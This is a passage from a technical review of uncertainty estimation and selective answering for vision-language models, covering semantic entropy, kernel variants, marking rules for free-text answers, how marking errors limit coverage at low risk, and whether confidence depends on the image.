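Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined the method and tested it more broadly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Both groups worked with text-only questions, but the method needs only the question and a set of sampled answers, so it also applies to VLMs. The method has four steps.

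1. The model answers the same question several times, choosing at random among likely tokens. Farquhar and colleagues use ten samples. They also generate one answer with very little randomness, and this is the answer they mark as right or wrong.
2. A second model sorts the samples into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", the single word "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the sentence entails the word. "A red sofa" entails "a sofa" but not the other way round, so these two stay apart.
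3. The probabilities within each group add up. "Sofa", "couch" and "settee" together have .70, and "bench" has .30.
4. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the group probabilities:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x).$$

For the furniture this gives $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)=0.61$, and for the umbrella $\ln 2=0.69$.

| | Furniture | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest string | .34 | .50 |
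| Entropy over strings | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the likeliest meaning | .70 | .50 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Entropy over strings makes the furniture question look almost twice as uncertain as the umbrella question. Grouping puts the two in the right order.

A real system has only its samples, so it has to estimate the group probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the groups they find to sum to one. When a model's probabilities are hidden, they use each group's share of the samples as its probability. This discrete variant performs about as well.

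The ranking depends on the estimator. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues print averages $-\ln P(c\mid x)$ over the groups, giving each meaning equal weight however improbable it is. For the furniture this gives $(0.36+1.20)/2=0.78$, which is more than the 0.69 for the umbrella, so the order is wrong again. The 2024 version avoids this by weighting each group by its probability.

Entropy still differs from the quantity Chow's rule uses, because it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. For example, one question's best answer might have probability .65, with seven alternatives at .05 each, while another's has .60, with a single alternative at .40. Semantic entropy is 1.33 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so the answer that is more likely to be right ranks lower. The probability of the most likely meaning ranks them correctly. The agreement score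 that Welch and colleagues tested, which is the share of samples that match the most common answer, estimates this probability directly.

Grouping answers by meaning helps substantially on text tasks. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and task, with answers about a sentence long. On average, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of .790, compared with .691 for length-normalised entropy over strings.

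### Kernel variants

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when a broadcaster launched its digital service. The grouping step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the model looked uncertain although its answers did not conflict.

Kernel language entropy (KLE) keeps degrees of similarity. It starts from a matrix $W$ that holds the similarity of every pair among $N$ sampled answers. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$, the heat-kernel version computes

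$$L=D-W,\qquad K=e^{-tL},\qquad \bar K=\frac{K}{\mathrm{Tr}\,K},\qquad \text{KLE}=-\mathrm{Tr}(\bar K\ln \bar K).$$

The last expression is the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues of $\bar K$. With 20 answers and $t=0.3$, KLE is 3.0 if no two answers are at all similar, 0.3 if all are fully alike, and in between if they are partially similar. A related score applies the same entropy directly to a matrix of cosine similarities between the answers' vector representations.

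Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that graded scores make uncertainty depend on wording again. If every sampled answer means the same thing but the measured distances between them are above zero, the uncertainty is above zero too. This extra uncertainty is larger when a model varies its phrasing more, though wording has less effect than it did originally.

### Too few samples, and errors that repeat

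Sampling ten answers requires ten generations, and grouping them can take up to 45 pairwise comparisons, or 190 for 20 answers, each made in both directions. The method of Kuhn and colleagues usually needs far fewer because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. The comparing model is also small, so most of the computation goes into generating the answers.

Ten samples also give a coarse estimate. A system that counts samples, as the discrete variant does, correctly ranks the furniture question as less uncertain than the umbrella question only 60% of the time. It ties them 21% of the time and reverses them the other 19%.

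The coarseness matters most at low risk. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the discrete score has at most 42 levels. Every question on which all ten answers agree gets a semantic entropy of exactly zero, so the score cannot rank these questions against each other. If more than 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold brings the risk down to 1%, and C@1% is zero. The version that uses probabilities also gives all these questions a score of zero, because a single group always has a rescaled probability of one.

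The share of questions a system can answer at 1% risk therefore depends on how many questions the model gets wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not detect these errors. They designed it for arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the spread within a model's output distribution. This spread can be narrow even when the model's answer is wrong.

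Ta and colleagues show the problem in VLMs. In their example, the right answer is "bag", but the model answers "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is low, though a lenient marker might accept "pouch". They then collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly about deliberately misleading images, and split them by how sharply the model's internal representation of the image pointed to particular words. Semantic entropy was high when that representation was vague but stayed low when it was sharp, even though every answer was wrong. Slight changes to the image made the answers vary more.

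### Grouping mistakes

Semantic entropy is reliable only if its grouping step is accurate. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model they used for grouping was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Current models' answers vary much more in length, which makes them harder to group.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have refined the entropy formula but neglected how answers are compared. For 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest right answer with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin." with a full sentence that names Darwin and adds the year of publication. Both answers in each pair state the same fact, but an entailment model gave the pairs a mean score of only .29, because the short answer does not entail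 the extra detail. A general-purpose sentence encoder had the opposite problem. When they changed only the key fact in a right answer to a wrong one, the encoder still gave the two versions a mean similarity of .91.

They then trained an encoder for this one comparison. Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only language model, answered each of 3,160 factual questions ten times, and a larger model marked the answers. For the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, training pulled two right answers together and pushed the wrong one away:

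$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(a,\text{wrong})-\mathrm{sim}(a,\text{right})+0.2\big),$$

where $a$ is another right answer to the same question. Because the wrong answer shares the topic and often the phrasing, the encoder has to rely on the words that state the fact. With wrong answers from other questions instead, the results were clearly worse. The encoder reads the question together with each answer, and two answers join the same group if their similarity exceeds .5.

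The test changed only the comparison step and kept the entropy formulas. Three text models and three VLMs each answered questions from three datasets, for 18 combinations, with 20 samples per question and no limit on answer length. On average across the 18 combinations, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from .610 to .726, and that of heat-kernel KLE from .677 to .756. The table shows the visual datasets separately, including VizWiz, which consists of blind people's questions about their own photographs. The baseline is token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution over one answer, which takes little compute.

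| AUROC | Token entropy | Semantic entropy, entailment model | Semantic entropy, new encoder | KLE, entailment model | KLE, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdVQA | .608 | .637 | .666 | .675 | .683 |
| OK-VQA | .594 | .643 | .733 | .678 | .763 |
| VizWiz | .645 | .644 | .675 | .690 | .732 |
| Mean of three text datasets | .665 | .580 | .761 | .674 | .786 |

Most of the reported gain comes from text questions. Semantic entropy improved by an average of .05 on visual questions, compared with .18 on text, and more than half of the visual gain came from OK-VQA. With the entailment model, semantic entropy was not reliably better than token entropy. It did worse on text and no better on VizWiz, even though it needs 20 samples and token entropy needs only one answer.

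The improvement is consistent, though, as scores using the new encoder did better than their old counterparts in 120 of 126 comparisons. Three of the exceptions are kernel scores on AdVQA, and the other three are token entropy on HotpotQA, a text dataset. The encoder can also weight single tokens by their importance, which is why token entropy is included. In 232 right answers that contained the reference answer, the token with the most weight fell inside the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a random token. With a single generated answer, this weighting raised the average AUROC of token entropy from .640 to .678.

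The choice of baseline may make the encoder's gain look larger than it would be in practice. Hoche and colleagues compare their encoder with an entailment model from the DeBERTa family, while Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for grouping because its judgements agreed well with people's. The table's entailment scores therefore don't represent the best grouping available. However, a stricter threshold would have helped the encoder. Raising it from .5 to .7 increased the discrete variant's average AUROC from .724 to .751, the highest value in the test.

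The new encoder probably still merges many answers that contradict each other, because its mean similarity on the pairs with a swapped fact is .45, just below the threshold. Like the entailment models, it also compares answers without the image. If someone asks which cup is full, "the red one" and "the one on the left" are the same answer when the red cup is on the left, but comparing the texts can't establish that.

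The encoder cuts the time for comparing 20 answers from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds, but the system must still generate them all. Hoche and colleagues report AUROC and calibration rather than coverage at a fixed risk, so the gain in coverage at 1% risk is unknown.

### Answers that follow a reasoning text

Many recent VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it unclear which tokens to score. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives a tiny number that mostly reflects phrasing: 200 tokens at .95 each come to about .00004. Scoring only the answer tokens leaves out the doubt that the model resolved along the way. If $r$ is a reasoning text, the probability of the answer $s$ is an average over all the texts the model might have written,

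$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(s\mid r,x),$$

while the answer tokens after a single reasoning text give only one value of $P(s\mid r,x)$. If that text ends with "so it must be a bench", the word "bench" follows with a probability near one, right or wrong.

Welch and colleagues measured the effect on OK-VQA with Qwen3-VL-8B. They had the model answer directly, prompted it to reason first, and also tested a version trained to reason. The scores are PRR values.

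| Score | Direct answer | Reasoning on request | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the answer | .525 | .241 | .110 |
| Length-normalised probability | .498 | .176 | .071 |
| Agreement among ten samples | .436 | .478 | .502 |

The trained version was as accurate as the direct one (56.0% against 55.9%), so the loss comes from how the confidence scores rank the answers. To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions on which the reasoning text contained the final answer, masked every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The PRR of sequence probability rose from .141 to .475, close to the .498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to .210.

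Agreement among samples avoids the problem because each sample has its own reasoning text, and different texts can lead to different answers. But the model must now generate ten reasoning texts per question, and reasoning does not always make agreement a better confidence score. On a cat and dog breed recognition test, where reasoning did not raise accuracy, the PRR of agreement fell from .525 to .264 when the model was asked to reason.

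Reasoning makes answer-token scores less reliable in some models than in others. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked several VLMs 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and tested how well answer-token entropy separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones. The AUROC was .899 for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and .492, no better than guessing, for the version trained to reason. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from another developer, also reasons before answering but reached .716. Each AUROC is based on only 34 to 51 wrong answers.

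Singal also scored the reasoning by the average entropy of its tokens, which gave .647 for the Qwen model and .759 for GLM. In a small trial of the Qwen model on VQA-v2, this score reached .733 on 97 free-form answers, about 34 of them wrong, compared with .467 for the entropy of the answer tokens. On questions with numeric answers, the two were about equal, at .676 and .682.

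## When does an open-ended answer count as wrong?

Every risk figure depends on a rule that decides which answers are wrong. For a classifier, an answer is wrong if its label differs from the correct one, but free text has no equally simple rule. Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a dark blue sofa, the question is "What is the woman sitting on?", and the reference answer is "blue sofa". If a VLM answers "a navy couch", most people would accept that, but common marking rules give it anything from zero to full marks.

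### Four rules for one answer

Exact match compares the model's answer with the reference answer as strings and gives "a navy couch" zero. Graded agreement, the VQA accuracy measure, ignores articles and scores an answer by how many of ten people gave it. If six people wrote "blue sofa", three wrote "blue couch" and one wrote "navy couch", then "a navy couch" scores 0.3.

Text-similarity rules compute a score and accept every answer above a cut-off. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. If that series has $L$ words, the answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, then

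$$F_1=\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

| Answer | Exact match | Agreement with ten people | ROUGE-L F1 | Acceptable to most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue sofa | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| a navy couch | 0 | .3 | 0 | yes |
| a red sofa | 0 | 0 | .40 | no |
| The woman is sitting on a blue sofa | 0 | 0 | .40 | yes |

No cut-off in the ROUGE column separates the right answers from the wrong ones. The answer with the wrong colour scores the same as the correct full sentence, and "a navy couch" scores lower than both. An answer can also fail just because it is long. "The woman in the picture is sitting on a large blue sofa" scores .29, below even the lenient cut-off of .3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists published cut-offs from .1 to 1.0, and the best value varies by dataset.

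Other similarity rules compare vector representations, so they can score near-synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" as similar. But they also score "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as similar, as Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) point out in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. On answers from several VQA models, these rules matched human judgements even less closely than VQA accuracy did.

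The fourth option is to have a language model grade the answer. Mañas and colleagues give the model the question, the reference answers, the candidate answer and eight worked examples. It writes a short justification and then a rating $r$ of 1, 2 or 3, which they convert to a mark of $(r-1)/2$. A competent judge should give "a navy couch" full marks here, but lower marks if the question had been "Which shade of blue is the sofa?". Overall, this method agreed with human judgments significantly better than every other rule they tried, with any of three language models as the judge.

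The judge receives only text, though. If the sofa in the photograph is sky blue, "a navy couch" is wrong, but the judge can't detect the error from the reference answer "blue sofa". Adding a description of the image to the judge's prompt did not help significantly.

### Right answers that exact match rejects

Exact match served the classifiers of the 2022 study fairly well, because they had learned the annotators' phrasing from the training data, and a hand check found few unfair zeros. VLMs that answer in their own words lose more. Mañas and colleagues examined 400 answers that at least four of five people had accepted but that matched at most one of the reference answers. The most frequent causes were these, with some answers falling under more than one:

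- In 34% of cases, the question had several good answers. Asked what some sticks were for, people wrote "balance", "pushing" and "skating".
- In 28%, the answer was more or less detailed than the references, such as "pink" for flowers that others called "pink and orange and red".
- In 21%, the answer was a synonym or close to one.
- In 18%, the question was too broad or too poor to have a definite answer.

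A list of synonyms would therefore resolve only about a fifth of them. In another 8%, the people who had accepted the answer were mistaken, so human marks also contain errors.

Word matching works better when the answers are names, because a name such as Karel Kryl has no common synonym. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian places and people, some with photographs. They found that word-overlap rules agreed surprisingly well with human graders.

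### Why people disagree about visual questions

*Visual Question* (2016) reports that ten people who answer the same visual question regularly give up to three different answers. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) investigated the causes using 29,921 questions from blind people in VizWiz and 15,034 questions from VQA-v2, leaving out questions whose ten answers were all identical. Five workers looked at each question with its answers and ticked any of nine reasons for the differences. A reason counted if at least two workers chose it.

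Ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, differences in the level of detail to 72.9%, and synonyms to 68.3%. Careless or malicious answers, a common concern with paid online workers, accounted for about 1%. These percentages cover only questions on which people's answers differed, so they don't measure how often people differ. The threshold of two votes out of five is also lenient, and a worker who sees ten conflicting answers may tick "ambiguous" just because they conflict.

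The two datasets gave similar results except in two respects. Poor images were a cause for 23.8% of the VizWiz questions but 2.6% of those from VQA-v2, because blind photographers can't check whether a picture is sharp or shows the object. Difficult questions were more common in VQA-v2 (12% against 3%), whose question writers were told to try to stump a "smart robot".

Ambiguity can lie in the question or in the picture. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) covers only questions whose wording has more than one reading, and distinguishes these from visual ambiguity and from questions that leave out necessary detail. In VizWiz, many cases come from the question and picture together. For example, someone asks "What is this?" about a photograph with several objects, and the answers include "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart".

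### Should a system abstain when several answers are acceptable?

Graded agreement can give high scores to a few competing answers. If ten people split four, three and three over where the baby elephants are ("right", "on the grass", "next to mom and dad"), each answer scores at least .9. But if five different answers come from two people each, the highest possible score is .6, and if all ten people answer differently, it is .3. A selector trained on these scores will learn to avoid questions that draw many different answers, however good the model's answer is.

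Confidence scores are also too low on the same questions. If a VLM divides its probability equally among the three places, its semantic entropy is $\ln 3=1.10$, well above the 0.69 for the umbrella, where it was split evenly between two colours, even though all three places may be correct. A probability of one third implies a two-thirds chance of error only when the answers are mutually exclusive, as a classifier's labels are.

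Whether the system should abstain depends on why the answers differ. If they are all true answers to the same reading of the question, it should give one of them, since the person asking loses nothing. A question with several readings is riskier, because "a shopping cart" may be true but describe the wrong object. The system would help more by naming the object or asking which one the person means than by abstaining. If the photograph is blurred, it should abstain and ask for another.

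Bhattacharya and colleagues propose predicting the reason in advance, so that a user knows whether to retake the photograph or reword the question. The choice won't always be clear, because more than half of their questions had three reasons at once. A single confidence score can't show which of the two is needed. Whitehead and colleagues noted that some of the questions their systems declined were ambiguous or unanswerable, but they counted these like any other abstention in their risk figures.

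### How marking errors limit coverage

Small marking errors can destroy a measurement at low risk. Suppose a rule rejects 2% of right answers at random and makes no other mistakes. If the true risk at some threshold is $\rho$, the measured risk is on average

$$\rho+0.02\,(1-\rho).$$

The measured error rate never falls below 2%, because raising the threshold removes wrong answers but the scoring still marks the same share of right answers as wrong. The table shows the effect on a perfect selector for a model that answers 80% of 10,000 questions correctly.

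| Measure | Perfect marking | 2% of right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| C@1% | 80.8% | usually below 1% |
| C@5% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| AURC | .021 | .041 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | .96 |

C@1% doesn't fall to exactly zero, because the system answers some questions before the first unfair rejection, and by chance that run is sometimes long. In just over half of such trials, the system ends up answering fewer than 100 questions, however large the test set. C@5% barely changes. Zero coverage at 1% risk on free-text answers may therefore reflect a paper's marking rule, and such a result could not be used to distinguish a perfect selector from a mediocre one.

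AUROC hides the problem. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a formula for marks that flip at random in either direction with probability $p$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\text{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p.$$

With $p=.02$, an AUROC of .85 falls to .836. The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. For a model with 80% accuracy, the same flips lower the AUROC to about .82, which is still a modest drop compared with the steep fall in C@1%.

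Language-model judges are not accurate enough to avoid this. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) compared judges with the majority of human markers on text questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The best kappa was .93, conventionally called "almost perfect", and some judges reached only .71 on one task. A kappa of .93 means that the judge and the human majority disagree on 3.5% of answers if half the answers are right, and on 2.2% if 80% are right. Both figures exceed the 1% that the judge is supposed to measure, though the effect on that measurement depends on how many of the disagreements concern confident answers.

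People don't always agree on whether an answer to a visual question is correct. In *CUS-QA*, two markers judging Czech answers to text questions agreed with a kappa of about .9. On the visual questions, kappa was .65 for answers in Czech and .58 for answers in English. But the Slovak markers reached about .9 on both text and visual questions, so pictures alone don't explain the difference. In the study by Mañas and colleagues, five people who saw the image and the question judged each answer. Their agreement on a similar scale was .62, even after the researchers had removed low-quality marks.

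One practical remedy is to check by hand the highest-confidence answers that were marked wrong, because these determine coverage at low risk. The check must also include some answers marked correct, since otherwise it can only raise the measured coverage.

### When length affects both confidence and marks

Santilli and colleagues prove that if marking errors are independent of the confidence score, they pull every selector's AUROC towards .5 but leave the selectors' expected ranking unchanged, as long as the marks are better than chance. If the errors and the confidence score depend on a common factor, the ranking can change.

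Answer length can affect both the confidence score and whether an answer is marked correct. For example, a correct twelve-word answer about a blue sofa gets a low sequence probability, as long answers generally do, and a low ROUGE score because ten of its words are missing from the reference. The system withholds the answer, and because ROUGE marks it wrong, the evaluation credits the confidence score with detecting an error.

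Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores under seven marking rules, using four text-only datasets and four language models of about seven billion parameters. Changing only the marking rule changed how the scores ranked. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with the proper uncertainty scores under word-overlap and vector-similarity rules, but came last when language models judged the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more closely than the other rules did.

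*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect for two language models on three sets of text questions. The table shows AUROC for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, when answers are graded by ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and when they are graded by GPT-4o-mini. The first two scores use the model's internal representations.

| Uncertainty score | Marks from ROUGE-L | Marks from the judge |
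|---|---|---|
| eRank | .925 | .678 |
| EigenScore | .873 | .669 |
| Perplexity | .852 | .584 |
| Semantic entropy | .836 | .729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place in this table to first. The paper reports a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but that is relative to the new value; relative to the old value, the fall is 31%. For Mistral, EigenScore and eRank correlated strongly with answer length (.89 and .80), which fits the explanation. Perplexity fits less well because it tended to be lower for longer answers. The effect also varies by model. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, using the judge's marks raised the AUROC of perplexity from .733 to .789 and of semantic entropy from .769 to .832.

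The judge in this comparison also makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 answers, people agreed with 74% of its "wrong" marks, compared with 40% of ROUGE's. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so both rates are probably higher on ordinary answers.

The two studies disagree on whether answer length is a useless signal when a judge grades the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when the prompt contained five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of .713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy at .732 and ahead of perplexity at .635. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, which makes length mostly a matter of style. *The Illusion of Progress* used a prompt for concise answers, so a long answer may mean the model is padding or compounding a mistake. Length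 can be a real signal or an artefact depending on the setting, so an evaluation should include it as a baseline.

Relying on a single judge also adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that AUROC could vary with the choice of judge model and prompt, with a standard deviation of up to .04, about the size of many differences between methods. Averaging the AUROCs from four varied judges halved this standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges brought little further benefit.

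They also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient rule. Perplexity was among the three best scores on 12.5% of the question-answering datasets with averaged judges, and on 44% with the most favourable rule for each dataset. For the lowest token probability, the figure rose from 12.5% to 50%.

These studies used text questions, but Sarkar and colleagues' results on image captions also depend on how correctness is measured. They count a caption as correct if its similarity to human captions exceeds a cut-off they set empirically, and they measure similarity in two ways, with CIDEr and METEOR. On the MS-COCO photographs, the same selector with the same captions had an AURC of .109 under CIDEr and .286 under METEOR. The order of two competing selectors also reversed, with .146 against .158 under CIDEr and .321 against .316 under METEOR, though these gaps are too narrow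 to support a ranking.

Some selectors use a language model to judge whether an answer is right. If the same model also grades the answers for the evaluation, its errors in the two tasks will be correlated. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the selector's measured performance.

### Why C@r, AURC and AUROC can disagree

Even if every answer is marked correctly, the choice of measure can determine which selector scores better. The earlier disagreement between AURC and AUROC came from models with different accuracy, but it can also arise when two selectors rank the same answers. In this example, both selectors rank the same ten answers, of which seven are right and three are wrong.

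| | Selector X | Selector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Order, most confident first | 1 wrong, 7 right, 2 wrong | 4 right, 3 wrong, 3 right |
| C@0% | 0% | 40% |
| C@15% | 80% | 40% |
| AURC | .324 | .197 |
| AUROC | .67 | .57 |

Selector X wins on C@15% and AUROC, and selector Y on C@0% and AURC. AUROC counts every right-wrong pair equally, wherever it stands in the order. AURC gives most weight to the top, because a wrong answer in place $k$ raises the risk at every later coverage. Among $n$ answers it adds

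$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

to the area. With ten answers, that is .293 for a mistake in first place and .010 for one in last place. C@r depends on a single level of risk and ignores how the selector behaves at all others.

An operator who can tolerate one error in a hundred should therefore look at C@1%, since a good AUROC may come from ranking answers that the system would withhold anyway. But measuring C@1% reliably takes many questions. On a benchmark of 300, a system that stays within the 1% limit can make no errors if it answers fewer than 100 questions, one if it answers 100, and two if it answers 200.

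Suppose the wrong answers are in places 40, 95, 180 and 190, with more after that. The largest acceptable set is the first 39 answers, so C@1% is 13%. If a marker decides that the answer in place 95, perhaps "navy couch", was right after all, the system can give 179 answers with one mistake, and C@1% rises to 60%.

Whitehead and colleagues' test set was large enough that even CLIP-ViL's low coverage with MaxProb allowed for about 70 full errors. A low risk measured on only a few hundred questions is weak evidence, even when the grading is free of errors. A system would have to give 299 answers without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its true risk, at a threshold fixed beforehand, is below 1%.

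## Does confidence depend on what is in the image?

Marking answers accurately doesn't fix a confidence score that barely depends on the image. A VLM may give an answer a high probability because that answer usually follows that question, whatever the image shows. A threshold on such a score selects questions with predictable answers, and the model doesn't always get those right.

### How a model can be confident from the question alone

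A VLM converts the image into visual tokens, places them before the question, and predicts the answer from the combined sequence. This design does not force the prediction to depend on the visual tokens. Bananas are nearly always yellow in both text and photographs, so a model can learn to answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the image.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, call such answers visually ungrounded. They cite earlier work in which some attention heads, the components that set how strongly one token influences another, gave text up to five times as much weight as the image. They also cite work in which a model's answer probabilities hardly changed when a blank picture replaced the real one.

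On ordinary photographs the language prior is usually right, so the problem barely shows in a model's accuracy until images contradict expectations. The VILP dataset tests for this with 300 ordinary images and two misleading variants of each. Ta and colleagues measured how well confidence scores separated Qwen2.5-VL's right answers on VILP from its wrong ones. Average token entropy had an AUROC of .507 and semantic entropy .535, both close to guessing. On A-OKVQA, which pairs ordinary images with questions that need everyday knowledge, the same scores reached .625 and .702. For another model, Gemma3, semantic entropy separated them better, with an AUROC of .660 on VILP and .732 on A-OKVQA.

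### Comparing the answer with and without the image

One can test whether an answer depends on the image by asking the same question without the image and comparing the probabilities. Suppose that without an image, a model gives "yellow" a probability of .95 and "blue" .01. The table shows what might happen when the image is present, including two possible responses to a photograph of a banana painted blue.

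| Photograph | "Yellow" | "Blue" | Answer | Its probability with the image | Its probability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary banana | .98 | .01 | yellow, right | .98 | .95 |
| Blue banana, image used | .12 | .85 | blue, right | .85 | .01 |
| Blue banana, image ignored | .93 | .04 | yellow, wrong | .93 | .95 |

With a threshold of .9 on MaxProb, the system gives the wrong answer "yellow" and withholds the right answer "blue". The image-removal test clearly distinguishes them, because the image raised the probability of "blue" by .84 and slightly lowered that of "yellow".

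The comparison can also cover the whole distribution instead of one answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_k P_k\log_2(P_k/M_k)$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If all other colours share the remaining probability, the divergence is .66 when the model uses the image of the blue banana and .01 when it ignores it. For the ordinary banana it is also .01, although that answer is right.

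The test therefore measures whether the image changed the prediction, not whether the answer is correct. A prediction can stay the same because the model did not use the image or because the image supported the answer the model would have given anyway. A large change can also accompany a wrong answer, as when a model misreads a blurred photograph and answers "purple". A selector that rejected every answer with a small change would abstain on most questions about ordinary bananas, even when the model is right.

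How much a model relies on the image carries some information about whether its answer is correct. In the paper that describes Token-SAR, Hoche and colleagues ran several VLMs on OK-VQA with and without the image and compared the hidden representations. On average, the representations differed more between the two conditions for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones.

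### Removing part of the evidence

Confidence should also fall when a model receives less evidence and becomes less accurate as a result. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 questions from NExT-QA, a dataset about short video clips. The model received up to 18 frames from each clip, chose one of five answers, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The multiple-choice format avoids the problems of wording and marking, but the result may not carry over to free-text answers.

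With all the frames, thresholding on stated confidence worked well. When the system gave every valid answer, its coverage was 98.7% and its risk was 23.6%. A threshold of .71 lowered the risk to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage, and a threshold of .92 lowered it to 1.9%, or one error in 52 answers, at 17.3% coverage.

Ortiz then cut the evidence to six frames per clip. Mean stated confidence fell only from .832 to .804, and the median stayed at .9. Accuracy also fell only slightly, from 76.4% to 72.6%, probably because neighbouring frames show much the same thing. Ortiz argues that confidence should have fallen much further because two thirds of the frames were gone. But selection depends on the probability that an answer is right, and judged by accuracy, confidence fell by nearly the right amount. The old threshold still kept the risk at 9.3%, but coverage fell by ten points.

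The overall figure hides differences between types of question, each with 100 examples. The table shows results at the same threshold of .71.

| Type of question | Coverage, all frames | Coverage, six frames | Risk, all frames | Risk, six frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 57% | 40% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Order of events | 53% | 40% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| What the clip shows | 81% | 81% | 7.4% | 13.6% |

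On questions about what the clip shows, coverage didn't fall and the risk nearly doubled, with 11 errors instead of 6. This is the failure Ortiz describes, although the counts are small. On the other two types, the system began abstaining more than it needed to.

Token probability gives stronger evidence of a failure, because it barely changed when half the clip was missing. In a separate run, Ortiz asked the model for a single letter and normalised the probabilities of the five options. When all six frames came from the first half of the clip, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen option fell only from .871 to .861. With six frames from the second half, accuracy fell to 78.7% and the mean probability was .872.

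### Image, question, or both

A model should be cautious when a photograph is blurred, a question is vague, or a clear question is asked about the wrong photograph, but its confidence score may reflect only some of these problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *VLM-UQBench*. They used the votes that Bhattacharya and colleagues had collected on why people's answers to VizWiz questions differ, and had three experts remove unclear cases.

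- The image set has 150 questions for which at least four of five workers blamed a poor picture.
- The text set has 150 questions that at least three of five called invalid or subjective.
- The cross-modal set has 122 questions for which all five chose the same reason, either an ambiguous question (113) or an answer that isn't in the picture (9).
- The clean set has 150 questions with few such votes.

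The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy for nine VLMs. AUROC here is the chance that a question from one of the uncertain sets gets a higher uncertainty score than a clean question. It doesn't measure whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns cover only the image set. They show the AUROC when answer length is used as the uncertainty score, and the share of responses in which the model declined to answer. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures in these two columns come from a rerun.

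| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal | Length alone, image | Refusals, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | .85 | .89 | .80 | .75 | 27% |
| Gemma 4 12B | .77 | .84 | .81 | .87 | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | .82 | .85 | .77 | .50 | 8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | .87 | .87 | .81 | .65 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .82 | .86 | .73 | .71 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .76 | .83 | .67 | .74 | 24% |
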